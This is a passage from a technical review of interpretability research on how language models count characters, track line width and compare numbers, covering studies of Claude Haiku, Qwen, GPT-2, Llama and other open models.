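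Five first-layer heads predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads from the first two layers reach 0.97. The second-layer heads sharpen the first layer's estimate. The MLPs have about a quarter of the attention heads' effect on the count.

These heads measure from a newline, so diverting their attention should disturb the count. The string @@ can do this because it is a delimiter in git diffs, which record changes to code, and a line count might sensibly restart there. When Gurnee and colleagues inserted it into the aluminum example without changing the line's length, some heads attended to it as well as to the newline, and the model no longer predicted the line break correctly. They tried 180 two-character strings, and most changed the newline's probability only moderately from its original 0.79. The few that disrupted it badly were mostly code delimiters, and strings that diverted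 more attention tended to have larger effects.

### Ten features and a curve

The ten sparse features for the character count have overlapping ranges. One is active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65, and for most counts two are active. The ranges widen as the count grows. Dictionaries of different sizes produced features with very similar ranges, so the ranges are probably not an artifact of one dictionary. Some features also depend on the line width. Of three that cover roughly 20 to 45 characters, one is active at every width, one is more active on wide lines, and one is more active when the count is close to the edge of the line.

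With so few features, a threshold test by summation adds only a few terms. The one-hot code needed 50 units to test for n > 100. If ten features were evenly spaced over 150 characters, only about three would peak above 100, and even fewer do because the features widen at higher counts. But the sum would rise as gradually as the side of a feature that spans 20 characters or more.

The ten features closely trace the curve formed by the average vectors for the 150 counts, with slight kinks near each feature's direction. The curve's top six principal components capture 95% of the variance. Gurnee and colleagues also trained 150 logistic probes, one for each count. Both the probes' responses and the cosines between the average vectors show the ringing expected of a place code in few dimensions. This ringing becomes more pronounced over the first four layers as the tuning sharpens.

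Two interventions show that the model uses these dimensions. Removing them at one early layer greatly changed the model's predictions only where the next token was a newline. In the aluminum example, Gurnee and colleagues also replaced only the six-dimensional part of the vector with its average for a different count, at three early layers and the last two tokens, and this changed whether the model broke the line.

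Both interventions act on all six dimensions together, which would include any magnitude direction that runs through the curve, so they can't show whether later layers read one direction or combine several. The features don't show this either, because a sparse dictionary can divide a smooth curve into hill-shaped pieces however the model reads it. Shifting the residual stream along a single direction, as in the test for position neurons, would be more informative.

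### What the linear probe implies

The linear probe's R² of 0.985, measured after the second layer, leaves 1.5% of the variance unexplained. Counts spread evenly over 1 to 150 have a standard deviation of 43.3, so the typical error is 43.3 × √0.015, or 5.3 characters. In text with many different widths, low counts are more common because every line has them. With equal amounts of text at each width from 15 to 150, the standard deviation would be about 33 and the typical error about 4 characters.

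The logistic probes have a root mean squared error of 5, even though they can follow the curve and the linear probe can't. The comparison is rough because the two kinds of probe minimise different losses, but it suggests that most of the error comes from the model's estimate of the count, and little from projecting a curve onto a line. If the early heads' estimate is off by five characters, encoding it better can't correct it.

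One ReLU neuron with the linear probe's weights and a boundary midway between 100 and 101 would be wrong 46% of the time at character 101, 20% at 105 and 1.5% at 112, if the errors are normal with a standard deviation of 5.3 at every count. This is accurate enough to signal that a line has probably passed a 100-character limit, but too coarse to decide whether a short word still fits.

Gurnee and colleagues began with one-dimensional linear probes. These fit well but didn't help much in finding the mechanism, partly because the researchers were probing for quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly, such as a mixture of token position and line width. They learned which quantities to look for from the sparse features.

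### Heads that detect the edge of the line

Newline tokens have their own family of features, which respond to ranges of line width much as the count features respond to ranges of the count. The model seems to compute line width by counting the characters between adjacent newlines, using a partly different set of heads. Gurnee and colleagues did not determine how the model combines the widths of several earlier lines.

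Boundary heads then compare the count with the width. Gurnee and colleagues report that the probes for a count and for the same width are only weakly aligned in the residual stream, with a cosine of about 0.25. After a boundary head's query and key weights transform the probes, each count probe aligns best with the probe for a slightly larger width, with a cosine close to 1. The head therefore attends most strongly to the newline when the line is a few characters short of full, whatever the line width. A random head in the same layer shows almost no such structure.

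A boundary head's response rises and then falls as the line fills up, so a single head's output is ambiguous. One head, for example, gives similar outputs with 5 and 17 characters remaining. Haiku resolves this with sets of about three heads with different offsets. In the set that Gurnee and colleagues examined most closely, one head's output changes most from 0 to 10 and from 15 to 20 characters remaining, another's from 10 to 20, and the third's from 5 to 15. Each head's outputs lie almost along a line, but together the heads produce a two-dimensional curve with evenly spaced values.

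A monotone attention score would have different values for 5 and 17. It would probably still need several heads, because softmax flattens the attention weight within a few characters of its midpoint.

The two-dimensional code for characters remaining passed the same causal tests as the count. Removing it had an effect only when the next token was a newline, and replacing its value in the aluminum example changed the newline prediction.

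In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) found the same arrangement in an open model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They gave it prompts with several random strings of equal length. The token that closes each string stores that string's length, as the newline does in wrapped text. When they replaced the activations at the first two closing tokens with those from shorter strings, the model usually predicted that the third string would end near the shorter length.

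Three heads in the same layer compare that stored length with the position in the current string. The two quantities lie on curves that the heads align, with ringing away from the best match. The best match is close to equality for two of the heads and shifted towards longer lengths for the third. The three heads share one set of keys, so their differences must come from their queries.

### A flat boundary for the next word

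The last step compares the characters remaining, m, with the length of the next word, j. About 90% of the way through the model, Gurnee and colleagues averaged the stream vectors for each value of m and each value of j from 1 to 15. The two sets of averages lie in nearly orthogonal subspaces and are only moderately curved. A flat boundary in the combined space separates the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't. The model should break the line when j − m is positive (Gurnee and colleagues print the inequality reversed).

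Suppose the averages for m lie along a direction p, those for j lie along an orthogonal direction q, and equal numbers have equal projections. A neuron with weights a(q − p) and no bias then computes

ReLU(a(j − m)).

The neuron is active for "aluminum", where j − m is 9 − 8 = 1, and inactive for "tin", where it is 4 − 8 = −4. This is the single-ReLU readout from earlier, applied to a difference with a threshold of zero. If p and q were the same direction, the stream would contain only the sum of m and j, and no neuron could recover the difference.

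The two codes' scales have to match, but the codes don't have to be straight or evenly spaced. Let f(m) and h(j) be the projections of the two codes onto the directions that the neuron compares. The boundary is correct for every pair only if f(m) lies between h(m) and h(m + 1) for every m. For example, both codes could be logarithmic, but combining a logarithmic code with a linear one would cause errors.

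On real text, the flat boundary has an AUC of 0.91 for predicting whether the next token should be a newline. A randomly chosen token before a line break therefore scores higher than a randomly chosen token elsewhere 91% of the time (chance is 50%). If both groups' scores were normal with equal spread, a cut-off midway between their means would misclassify about 17% of each group. That would mean about three false alarms on a 20-token line, so this boundary can't be the model's whole decision.

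Part of the error comes from the model's next-word predictions, and part from using a classifier with only three dimensions. Gurnee and colleagues also acknowledge that the flat boundary doesn't account for outputs that span several tokens.

### Break predictors and suppressors

The sparse features at this stage resemble threshold units on j − m. A break predictor is active only if the next token would take the line past its width, and it raises the probability of a newline. In the aluminum example, a break predictor influenced the output more than any other feature. Its two strongest inputs were a feature for the word "aluminum" and a boundary detector, an earlier feature that responds near the edge of the line regardless of the next word. The break predictor also lowered the probability of "aluminum".

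A break suppressor is active when the next token just fits, and it lowers the probability of a newline. It is active over a band of values of j − m rather than everywhere on one side of zero, and a straight code can't produce such a band. Each of these features applies a threshold to one linear readout of the stream. With a straight code, that readout would rise or fall steadily with j − m, so a feature that was active with one character to spare and inactive when the token was too long would also be active with 30 to spare.

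The band must therefore depend on curvature or on signals that appear only near the edge, such as those from the boundary detectors. Each suppressor may respond to a limited range of m and apply a threshold to j within that range. This would combine a place code for m with a monotone code for j, and it would explain why a model needs several suppressors.

Gurnee and colleagues show in an appendix that both kinds of feature come in families. Some members of both also lower the probability of long tokens in general. This helps when the model is wrong about the next word, because any word that comes next on the line must be short enough to fit. Predictors sometimes respond at tokens with no width, such as one that capitalises the following word, if that word would overrun the line.

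These are dictionary features, and it isn't known whether single MLP neurons have the same responses. The model also doesn't seem to apply the threshold to every possible next word. If it gave the newline the probability of all the words that are too long and left the others unchanged, its predictions at the end of a line would otherwise match those for the same text without newlines. Gurnee and colleagues found that the two sets of predictions were quite different.

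Haiku also represents a threshold in the opposite direction. After a line that ended early, some features respond according to how many characters were left. If eight characters were left, the next word must have needed more than eight, so these features help the model predict the first word of the new line.

### Open models

Sinii and Balagansky (2026), in *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, repeated the analysis on several families of open models. They wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters and counted a newline as correct if the model's most likely token at a line break contained one. For each model, they then fitted linear probes for the character count at every layer and kept the best. The errors in this table follow from the R² values, again assuming evenly spread counts:

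| Model | Newlines predicted | Best probe R² | Implied error, in characters | Variance of the averages in three components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.9% | 0.868 | 16 | 93.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | 0.852 | 17 | 95.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Not given | 0.791 | 20 | 97.1% |
| Pythia-160m | 36.1% | 0.744 | 22 | 95.4% |
| Pythia-410m | 63.8% | 0.724 | 23 | 97.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 63.9–75.1% (family) | 0.491 | 31 | 98.2% |
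| GPT-2 | 12.3–19.7% (family) | 0.363 | 35 | 78.8% |

Model size alone doesn't explain the differences in accuracy. GPT-2 XL predicted 19.7% of the newlines, while the smaller Pythia-410m predicted 63.8%. Sinii and Balagansky attribute the differences mainly to training data and how much formatted text it contains. The measure covers only places where a line should break, so it doesn't penalise a model for predicting newlines elsewhere.

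An accurate linear probe doesn't guarantee good line breaking, and good line breaking doesn't require an accurate probe. Pythia-160m has a slightly higher R² than Pythia-410m but predicts far fewer newlines. The Gemma-3 models predict at least 63.9% of newlines, although the best linear readout in Gemma-3-4B is off by about 31 characters. If Gemma-3-4B depended on one ReLU reading this direction, its line breaks would be much worse. The probes also peaked in later layers than in Haiku, and never in the first two.

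Many sparse features in Llama, Gemma-2 and GPT-2 have hill-shaped tuning curves. One in Llama-3.1-8B peaks near character 62, and one in Gemma-2-9B peaks near character 69. In each model, the peaks of the 20 features that vary most with position cover almost the entire line. Sinii and Balagansky chose features by how much their average activity varies with position, a method that can find hills as well as ramps.

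Automatically generated descriptions of these features often sounded plausible but left out the features' role in tracking position, so the tuning curves were still needed.

If an experiment uses only lines of 150 characters, a feature that peaks at character 62 also peaks with 88 characters remaining, so the experiment can't separate the count from the distance to the edge. Gurnee and colleagues varied the width, so Haiku's features don't have this problem.

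The curves in these models may contain a usable magnitude direction. Sinii and Balagansky of T-Tech report in the online version of their work that the two largest components complete about one turn over the line in Llama, Qwen3 and Gemma-2. The full curve is closer to a helix than to a closed circle, which would have no monotone direction. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that two components in Llama-3.1-8B rotate with the count while a third rises almost monotonically. A ReLU neuron could use that third component alone to detect roughly when the count exceeds a threshold.

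Todd and colleagues then tried to improve the helix. On text wrapped at widths of up to 300 characters, Llama's line breaks were off by 13.5 characters on average. Training a small set of added weights to predict the text reduced this error to 4.6 characters. Training such weights instead to move the internal vectors towards an ideal helix, without using the model's output, reduced it to 7.3.

This is evidence that the geometry matters for line breaking, but not that the helix is solely responsible for it. When Todd and colleagues copied the improved helix into the original model, the improvement did not carry over, so the training must also have changed something outside the dimensions it targeted.

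A single ReLU should be most useful when a network is trained on only one line width, because the network could then learn a fixed threshold. Chaudhari's *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* reports that a small transformer trained on this task began to predict line breaks accurately as its character counts formed an ordered one-dimensional curve. Removing the dimensions that hold the count had no effect early in training but did more damage as the curve took shape. The curve is one-dimensional in the sense that a single number gives the position along it, which is true of a helix as well as a straight line.

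## Comparing two numbers

Testing whether x exceeds y is a threshold test on x in which the threshold, y, varies with the input. If the two numbers lie on separate magnitude directions, one neuron can do this by computing ReLU(a(x − y)), as in the test for whether the next word fits on a line. The term −ay replaces the bias −ac used for a fixed threshold c. If both codes are logarithmic, the neuron computes ReLU(a ln(x/y)), which depends only on the ratio of the two numbers.

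With a place code, the neuron can no longer add up the units above c, because c is different each time. Suppose that x adds f(x) to the neuron's readout and y subtracts h(y), whatever code each number is in. The two scales must match, as in the line-break test, which here means that h(y) must lie between f(y) and f(y + 1) for every y. One neuron can therefore compare all pairs only if its readout rises steadily with x and falls steadily with y.

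A network without a clean readout of this kind can split the comparison across many neurons. With one-hot codes, it could have one neuron for each value c of y, with a weight of 1 on y's unit c, a weight of 1 on every x unit above c, and a bias of −1. This neuron is active only if y is c and x is larger than c, so the neurons' outputs sum to 1 if x is larger than y and to 0 otherwise. For two-digit numbers, this takes 89 neurons instead of one.

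### A direction for each number in Qwen

*When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues, 2026) studies how the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct compares numbers. The prompt contains an example, "The maximum of 12 and 4 is 12", followed by the same sentence with two new numbers and the answer missing. The model answers correctly for all 8,010 ordered pairs of distinct two-digit numbers.

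In layer 13, the vectors at the first number's last token lie on a curve. Hindupur and colleagues searched this space for a single direction that affects the comparison. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that replacing an activation's component along it changes the answer as intended. In one of their tests, the prompt contains 12 and 61, and the replacement component comes from a run with 99 and 61. The patch makes the first number count as the larger one without changing its digits, so the model answers 12.

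The trained direction, u, had this effect in 94% of 400 new prompts. The projection onto u increases roughly with the logarithm of the number.

The comparison has to wait until the model reaches the second number. One attention head in layer 14 attends to the first number regardless of its value. It copies the magnitude to the second number's position, along a new direction v₁. The second number already lies along a direction v₂ there, and the residual stream adds the two:

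v₁ f₁(y₁) + v₂ f₂(y₂),

where y₁ and y₂ are the numbers and f₁ and f₂ are nearly monotone functions.

The change of direction matters because if both numbers were written along the same direction, only their sum could be recovered. The original direction u is much more closely aligned with v₂ than v₁ is. After the copy, v₁ and v₂ have a cosine of −0.08, so pairs of numbers spread out over a plane. A straight line in this plane separates the pairs with a larger first number from those with a larger second number.

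The next table gives the share of prompts in which a patch reversed the comparison, judged by the first digit of the answer. The columns are separated by which number differed between the two runs.

| Component replaced | First number changed | Second number changed |
|---|---|---|
| u, at the first number | 94% | – |
| Whole layer-13 vector, at the first number | 7% | – |
| v₁, at the second number, before the MLP | 71% | – |
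| v₂, at the second number | 0% | 79% |
| Plane of v₁ and v₂, before the MLP | 81% | 95% |
| Whole layer-14 vector, at the second number | 83% | 99% |

The plane has nearly the same effect as the whole vector, although it spans only two of the stream's 3,584 dimensions. Hindupur and colleagues also set the two coordinates to the averages for other numbers, and the model's answers changed along a boundary roughly parallel to the separating line. These results are much stronger evidence for a magnitude direction than a good linear probe would be.

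The results for the first number are harder to interpret. Replacing the whole vector makes the same change along u but reversed only 7% of the comparisons, so the rest of the vector must have cancelled most of the effect. Hindupur and colleagues warn that DAS can find shortcuts, which are directions that change the answer when patched even though the model doesn't normally use them. A direction trained on 16 examples, for instance, worked on all 16 but on only 69% of new ones, so they used 128. The evidence for v₂ avoids this problem because v₂ is a principal component, found without training on the model's answers.

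The tests also provide little evidence about precision. The two numbers always had different first digits, and the patching experiments used gaps of more than 10, so the first digits alone were always enough to determine which number was larger. The model compares 52 and 58 correctly, but these experiments don't show that the plane separates them.

### Local comparisons first

Qwen seems to use more than one neuron to compare the numbers, although the plane contains everything a single comparison neuron would need. Hindupur and colleagues estimated how much each of the 37,888 neurons in the MLPs of layers 14 and 15 contributes to the effect of patching the plane. They ranked the neurons separately for changes to the first number and changes to the second. Twelve neurons, six in each layer, were in the top 20 of both rankings. Holding these twelve at their unpatched values greatly reduced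 the patch's effect.

Some of the six neurons in layer 14 compare the numbers only within a certain region of the plane. Others activate whenever the pair falls in a certain region, for example when one number is in a given range or when the two numbers are close together. The neurons in layer 15 combine these outputs. Their activation is positive when the second number is larger and negative when it is smaller, across the whole range. Several of them write the outcome to a single direction in the stream as a yes or no.

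A limited range doesn't require place-coded inputs here, because Qwen's neurons are gated. A ReLU neuron that reads the plane is active on one side of a straight line, but a gated neuron can be more selective. Consider a neuron that computes

SiLU(x − y) · (50 − x).

The neuron's output is about 100 for x = 40 and y = 30, practically zero if we swap the two numbers, and −300 for x = 60 and y = 30. It is therefore clearly positive only if x is larger than y and smaller than 50, even though both readouts are linear in x and y. Other neurons have to compensate for the negative outputs when x is above 50.

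Gating would also allow a comparison in one step. With a steady gate and a second readout of y₂ − y₁, a neuron in layer 14 would behave like the global ones in layer 15. The reason the model takes two steps is unknown, but it may be the logarithmic spacing, which crowds the larger numbers together. Neurons that work on separate ranges could each have weights suited to the spacing in their range.

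The evidence for the claim about threshold neurons is mixed. Qwen compares numbers using a monotone code, even though its number representations are curved. But it uses several neurons across two layers, when one neuron could be enough in principle.

Hindupur and colleagues show only that these components are sufficient, meaning that patching them can change the answer. They don't claim that the model needs them, since it may have other ways to solve the task. They studied one operation in one model, and their choice of model may matter. In the audit of 17 models described earlier, *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* found that bell-shaped neurons were common among the 30 best number-tuned neurons in Llama, Phi and Mistral models, but rare or absent among those in Qwen models. A Llama model might therefore rely less on monotone codes for the same task.

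### The largest of three

If three numbers each lie on their own magnitude direction, no choice of weights and threshold lets a single ReLU neuron detect whether the third is the largest. The neuron would have to be inactive for (50, 10, 40) and (10, 50, 40), because 50 is larger than 40 in both, but active at their midpoint, (30, 30, 40). A linear readout at the midpoint is the average of its values at the two ends, so if neither end is above the threshold, the midpoint can't be either.

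Hindupur and colleagues found that Qwen divides this problem into smaller ones by computing, at each number after the first, whether that number is the largest so far. At the third number, the model again adds the magnitudes along separate directions, and MLP neurons again make local comparisons. The result is another yes-or-no value along a single direction. An attention head in layer 20 then combines these results at the last token. The second number's magnitude had little effect at the third position, so the model probably determines in some other way whether the second number is the largest.

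### How GPT-2 chooses a later year

*How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023), the first detailed study of a comparison in a language model, found a less tidy mechanism. It tested GPT-2 small on sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which the model should complete with a number above 32. On 10,000 sentences, the total probability of later years exceeded that of other years by 81.7 percentage points on average.

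They traced the computation by path patching, which replaces one component's input and lets the change reach the output only along a chosen route. The replacement input had 01 as the start year, so patching a component that uses the start year would shift the output toward years that are too early. This identified a group of attention heads in layers 5 to 9 and the last four MLPs. When only this group received the real start year, the model kept about 89% of its performance.

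The attention heads bring the start year to the end of the sentence. Hanna and colleagues interpreted the heads' output by multiplying it by the matrix that turns the final stream vector into token scores. The start year scored highest of all tokens in the vocabulary, so the heads represent a start year of 32 as a spike at 32, much like a one-hot code. MLPs 9 and 10 then raise the scores of later years. MLP 11 raises the scores of roughly the next 50 years, and MLP 8 acts mostly through the later MLPs.

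GPT-2 doesn't seem to depend on a magnitude direction, although the vectors that enter these MLPs are also ordered by start year along a curve and so could contain one. When Hanna and colleagues removed the ordered dimensions, performance hardly changed. Removing all linearly readable information about the year from the heads' outputs reduced the margin only from 81.7 to 64.7 points.

In MLP 10, most of the 3,072 neurons contribute almost nothing to the task, and none of the important ones computes "greater than" alone. Together, the ten most important neurons produce a rough version of it, and adding more makes the cutoff sharper.

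### Why the output needs several neurons

Much of the need for several neurons here comes from the output and would exist under any input code, although the computation looks like a sum over place-coded units. As Hanna and colleagues point out, a neuron's activation only scales its fixed row of output weights. After 1732 the model has to raise the probabilities of the years from 33 to 99, and after 1741 those of the years from 42 to 99, and one neuron can't produce both patterns by scaling the same row.

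A neuron that reads the difference between the two years wouldn't help either. If the score of each end year x were proportional to x − y, where y is the start year, then y would lower all the scores by the same amount. Such a shift doesn't change the relative probabilities that softmax gives the end years, so they would be the same for every start year, with no cutoff.

The model needs a separate threshold test for each end year, such as whether the start year is below 33 or below 34. These tests can all use the same magnitude direction with different biases, and each can raise the score of its own end year. Together they would form a thermometer code for the start year, with nearly a hundred neurons.

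Fewer neurons can approximate the comparison closely. We can write the comparison as a table with a row for each start year and a column for each end year, with a 1 wherever the end year is later and a 0 elsewhere. Each neuron adds a table in which every row is the same pattern, scaled by the neuron's activation for that start year. The best single neuron would account for 81% of the comparison table's sum of squares, and the best ten for 98%. Most of the remaining error would lie near the cutoff, so it isn't surprising that ten real neurons produce a blurred version of it.

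Qwen's task avoids this difficulty because the answer is one of two numbers already in the prompt. The comparison neurons only have to determine which one, and a single direction can record that. The two models' mechanisms may therefore differ as much because of the tasks as because of how the models represent numbers.

*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) later found more orderly units in the same MLP by replacing it with a transcoder, a wider network that imitates an MLP with few active features at a time. Each important feature in MLP 10 was most strongly tied to the start years at which it raises later years and lowers earlier ones. Such a feature is useful around one cutoff, and other features have to cover the rest, much like the local comparisons in Qwen.

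Hanna and colleagues doubt that the mechanism is a general comparison. For the prompt "17YY is smaller than 17", where YY is the start year, GPT-2 always repeated YY. When a sentence gave an event's end year and left its start year to be filled in, the model used the same components and wrongly predicted a later year. They suggest that the MLPs could work as a lookup table, with the years after each start year memorised.

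### Magnitude directions for birth years

In larger models, magnitude directions also exist for numbers that aren't in the prompt. In *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) asked Llama 2 13B for facts such as the birth years of well-known people. They took the stream vector at the last token of each name and applied partial least squares, a regression method that finds the directions that vary most closely with a given quantity. Seven directions together predicted the model's answers for birth years with an R² of 0.91.

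They then moved the vectors along one direction at a time. Without intervention, the model correctly outputs 1902 as Karl Popper's birth year. Moving along one direction could shift this answer to as early as 1880 and as late as 2012. The years almost always changed in the right order, but in jumps, such as from 1902 to 1929 and from 1968 to 2012. Across 100 people, the size of the shift and the answer had an average rank correlation of 0.84, where 1 would be a perfectly consistent order.

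A comparison needs only the order of the years, so jumps in the stated year wouldn't prevent it. A bigger concern is that the direction isn't specific to birth years. Shifts along it also changed the model's answers about when people died, with a correlation of 0.68. Heinzerling and Inui suggest that some directions represent small and large in general, although the effect may also reflect the real relationship between birth and death years. A neuron that reads such a direction could fail to distinguish two properties of the same person.

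El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning*, tested whether comparisons use these directions. They asked Llama 3 8B which of two people was born or died first, and which of two places has the higher latitude. They could predict each property from five directions with an R² above 0.8. They then shifted the second person or place along the first of these directions. For birth and death years, this changed many more answers than shifting it along a random direction did, and the birth-year result also held in Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. The effect occurred only in about the first half of the layers.

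The advantage over a random direction was small for latitude. The model was right on only 56% of those comparisons, so it may not have been comparing latitudes.

El-Shangiti and colleagues counted any changed answer as an effect. Their result shows that the direction affects the comparison, but it doesn't show that the answer changes when one birth year passes the other, as it should if a neuron responds to the difference between them. Testing this would require increasing the shift gradually and recording where each answer changes.

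### When the numbers are close

How well a comparison neuron can separate neighbouring numbers depends on how far apart their representations are. *Number Representations in LLMs* (2025) found that the representations of consecutive numbers get closer together as the numbers grow. This pattern appeared in principal components but not in directions fitted to predict the number, which can hide uneven spacing. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) tested several simple models of the distances between numbers' representations. The model based on the logarithm of the number explained 55–63% of the variation, and the one based on the number of digits explained 8–15%.

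Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, studied comparisons between numbers written in different notations, such as 5.7 × 10² and 580. They fitted linear probes to predict the logarithm of each number in seven open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In Mistral 7B, the typical error was 2.3% on artificial prompts and 19% on scientific papers. But across the models, comparing the probes' estimates for the two numbers worked no better than guessing when the numbers were within about 15% of each other.

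A probe trained directly on which number is larger did better than the two separate estimates, and in four of the seven models it did much better for close numbers. It read the last token of the prompt, after the model had processed both numbers. Another probe, for the logarithm of the ratio, also beat the separate estimates. The models therefore hold information about the comparison that a single magnitude direction for each number doesn't supply, at least as these probes estimate that direction. This information could come from the curved part of the code, from the digits, or from local comparisons like those in Qwen2.5.

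The comparison probes were more than 90% accurate in every model, but the models' answers were right only 50% to 70% of the time. The models often failed to use the information in their answers, even though it was in a form that one neuron could read. They made no mistakes when both numbers were in the same notation.

Ordinary fine-tuning on these questions raised the average accuracy of the answers from 57% to 92%, and training the internal vectors to support a comparison probe as well raised it to 95%. Yuchi and colleagues didn't intervene on the vectors while the models were answering, so they couldn't determine which directions the answers depend on.

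### Quantities with units

Units should be easy to handle with logarithmic codes, because multiplying by a unit's size becomes addition. To compare 110 cm with 1.2 m, a neuron could compute

ReLU(log 110 + log 0.01 − log 1.2 − log 1),

where the second and fourth terms are the sizes of the units in metres. With logarithms to base 10, the sum is −0.04, so the neuron is correctly silent. All it needs is a magnitude direction for each of the four terms.

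Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, found that models behave differently from the neuron above. They tested seven models from the Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families on lengths and masses. Accuracy was high when one quantity was much larger and fell sharply when the two were nearly equal. A noisy version of the neuron would produce the same pattern, so they examined which variables best predict a model's preference between the two answers.

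The table below gives the results for metric lengths in Qwen3-4B-Base. The last column covers only pairs whose lengths differ by a factor of at most about 1.6.

| Predictor of the model's preference | R², all pairs | R², close pairs |
|---|---|---|
| True log ratio of the two quantities | 0.69 | 0.02 |
| Log differences of the numerals and of the units | 0.71 | 0.06 |
| Only the signs of these two differences | 0.82 | 0.76 |

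For close pairs, the true ratio predicts almost none of the model's preference, while the signs of the numeral and unit differences predict most of it. The model behaves as if it tests whether the first numeral is larger and whether the first unit is larger, then combines the two results. For 110 cm and 1.2 m, the first length has the larger numeral and the second has the larger unit. Adding the base-10 log differences, 1.96 for the numerals and −2 for the units, would show that the second length is greater, but a yes-or-no threshold test discards their sizes.

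These errors are consistent with a network that applies threshold tests too early. Two steps on magnitude directions, one for the numerals and one for the units, would produce them, but so could other mechanisms.

Sasaki and colleagues also used DAS to find parts of the stream that carry the two differences. Patching these parts produced the predicted change in the models' answers more often than patching parts trained to carry each quantity's size in a common unit. But DAS could use 512 dimensions for each difference, so the experiment doesn't show that either difference lies on a single direction.

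### Neurons for ranges of results

The neurons that language models use for arithmetic often respond to a range of values. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined problems such as "226 − 68 =" in Llama 3 8B and three other models. One neuron in Llama 3 8B is strongly active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Other neurons respond when one of the numbers in the problem falls within a certain range, or when the problem fits a pattern, such as having an even first number.

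About 200 neurons (1.5%) in each middle and late layer were enough to produce the right answers. Nikankin and colleagues assigned 91% of these neurons to a simple rule. Many of the rules each give the correct number a small boost, and none identifies it alone. When they switched off all the neurons for one rule, accuracy fell from about 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on the problems that rule covers, and by less on other problems.

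The output again partly explains this pattern. A neuron whose output weights favour the numbers from 150 to 180 helps only when the answer is in that range. A threshold neuron that stayed active for all larger results would keep boosting the wrong numbers, and other neurons would have to cancel that effect.

In Llama 3 8B, a neuron that responds only to results between 150 and 180 could still read a magnitude direction for the result r, because the model's MLPs are gated. The product SiLU(r − 150) · (180 − r) is positive only in that range. But Nikankin and colleagues report similar results for Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, whose MLPs have no gates. In those models, a neuron that read only a magnitude direction would stay active above 180. If a neuron there responds only to a limited range, its input must include something else, such as the curved part of the number code or the outputs of earlier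 neurons.

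## Item counts, nesting depth and output length

When a model compares numbers, they are already in the prompt, but it has to work out for itself how many items a list has, how deeply a bracket is nested or how much of its answer is left to write. Several decisions that depend on these quantities are threshold tests, such as whether any bracket is still open or whether the answer has reached the requested length.

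### Counts that probes can read but edits rarely move

Dai and Fan (2026), in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, asked language models to count the identical items in a string, such as repeated letter "a"s separated by commas. Each model counted correctly up to some length and then failed within a narrow range of lengths. Across 205 models, the median limit was 50 items and the highest was 627.

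In six open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, linear probes at the prompt's last token predicted counts left out of the fitting with an R² of at least 0.94 at all four depths examined. The typical error was between 0.2 and 3.2 items and was largest in the last layer. In strings that mixed the target item with others, the directions for the count and the total length were nearly orthogonal, so the count probe wasn't just measuring position.

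Below a model's limit, the stream has a direction along which the projection rises with the count. Past the limit, the readout from the earliest layer examined keeps rising, though more slowly, while the readout from the last layer falls in all six models. A threshold neuron reading this direction in the last layer would therefore switch on and then off as the count grows. Suppose the readout equals the count up to a limit of 50, then falls by one for each extra item. A neuron with a threshold of 45 would be active from 46 to 54 items and inactive at 55.

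Dai and Fan set the last token's projection onto the count direction to the values for other counts, and the models gave the same answer at nearly every depth. The edits were large enough to test this, since in one model a shift of 20 items moved the last-layer vector by 57% of the distance between the vectors for real counts. Copying the whole last-layer vector from a prompt with a different count did transfer that prompt's answer, even when the projection was then set back to its value before the copy.

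A model could choose its answer from a magnitude direction. If the output token for the number k had a score of kn − k²/2, the token for k = n would always score highest, because the expression equals n²/2 − (n − k)²/2. These six models evidently don't do this.

The count has more influence at the items themselves. Dai and Fan replaced the count-related part of the vector with its value for a higher or lower count at every item from some point in the string onward. If the answer depended entirely on this part, shifting the count by one would change the answer by one. The table shows the layer with the largest effect in each model.

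| Model | Layer | Change in answer per item of shift | Same-sized shift in a random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-4-26b | 14 of 30 | 0.52 | −0.24 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 11 of 24 | 0.43 | −0.07 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 17 of 36 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| muse-glimmer-30b | 12 of 52 | 0.07 | −0.01 |
| llama-3.3-70b | 19 of 80 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| qwen3.6-35b | 19 of 40 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

In the three models that responded, the replaced part has 8 or 16 dimensions. It would include both a magnitude direction and any curved code around it, as would the six-dimensional patches for character counts, so the result is compatible with either.

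Another experiment suggests why editing a single token has so little effect. In gpt-oss-20b, Dai and Fan copied the vectors of the last eight items from a string of a different length and then added new items. The model continued from the copied count in 10 of 13 cases. Copying only one, two or four items had no effect, so the model seems to rebuild the count from several positions at once.

Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, found a similar result when models counted records scattered through a long passage. A linear probe for the number of records so far reached an R² of 0.91 in Qwen3-8B and 0.83 in Gemma-4-E4B, but shifting the vectors along the probe's direction did not reliably raise or lower the answer. The steering test used only ten prompts per model, each containing three records.

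When the models listed the records before answering, whole-vector patches did work. Shan and colleagues copied the vector for one listed record into the position of the record before it. Qwen then skipped a record in 24 of 30 cases, and Gemma in 21 of 30. The copied vectors also contained the record's content, so the models may have used that content instead of a count to find their place in the list.

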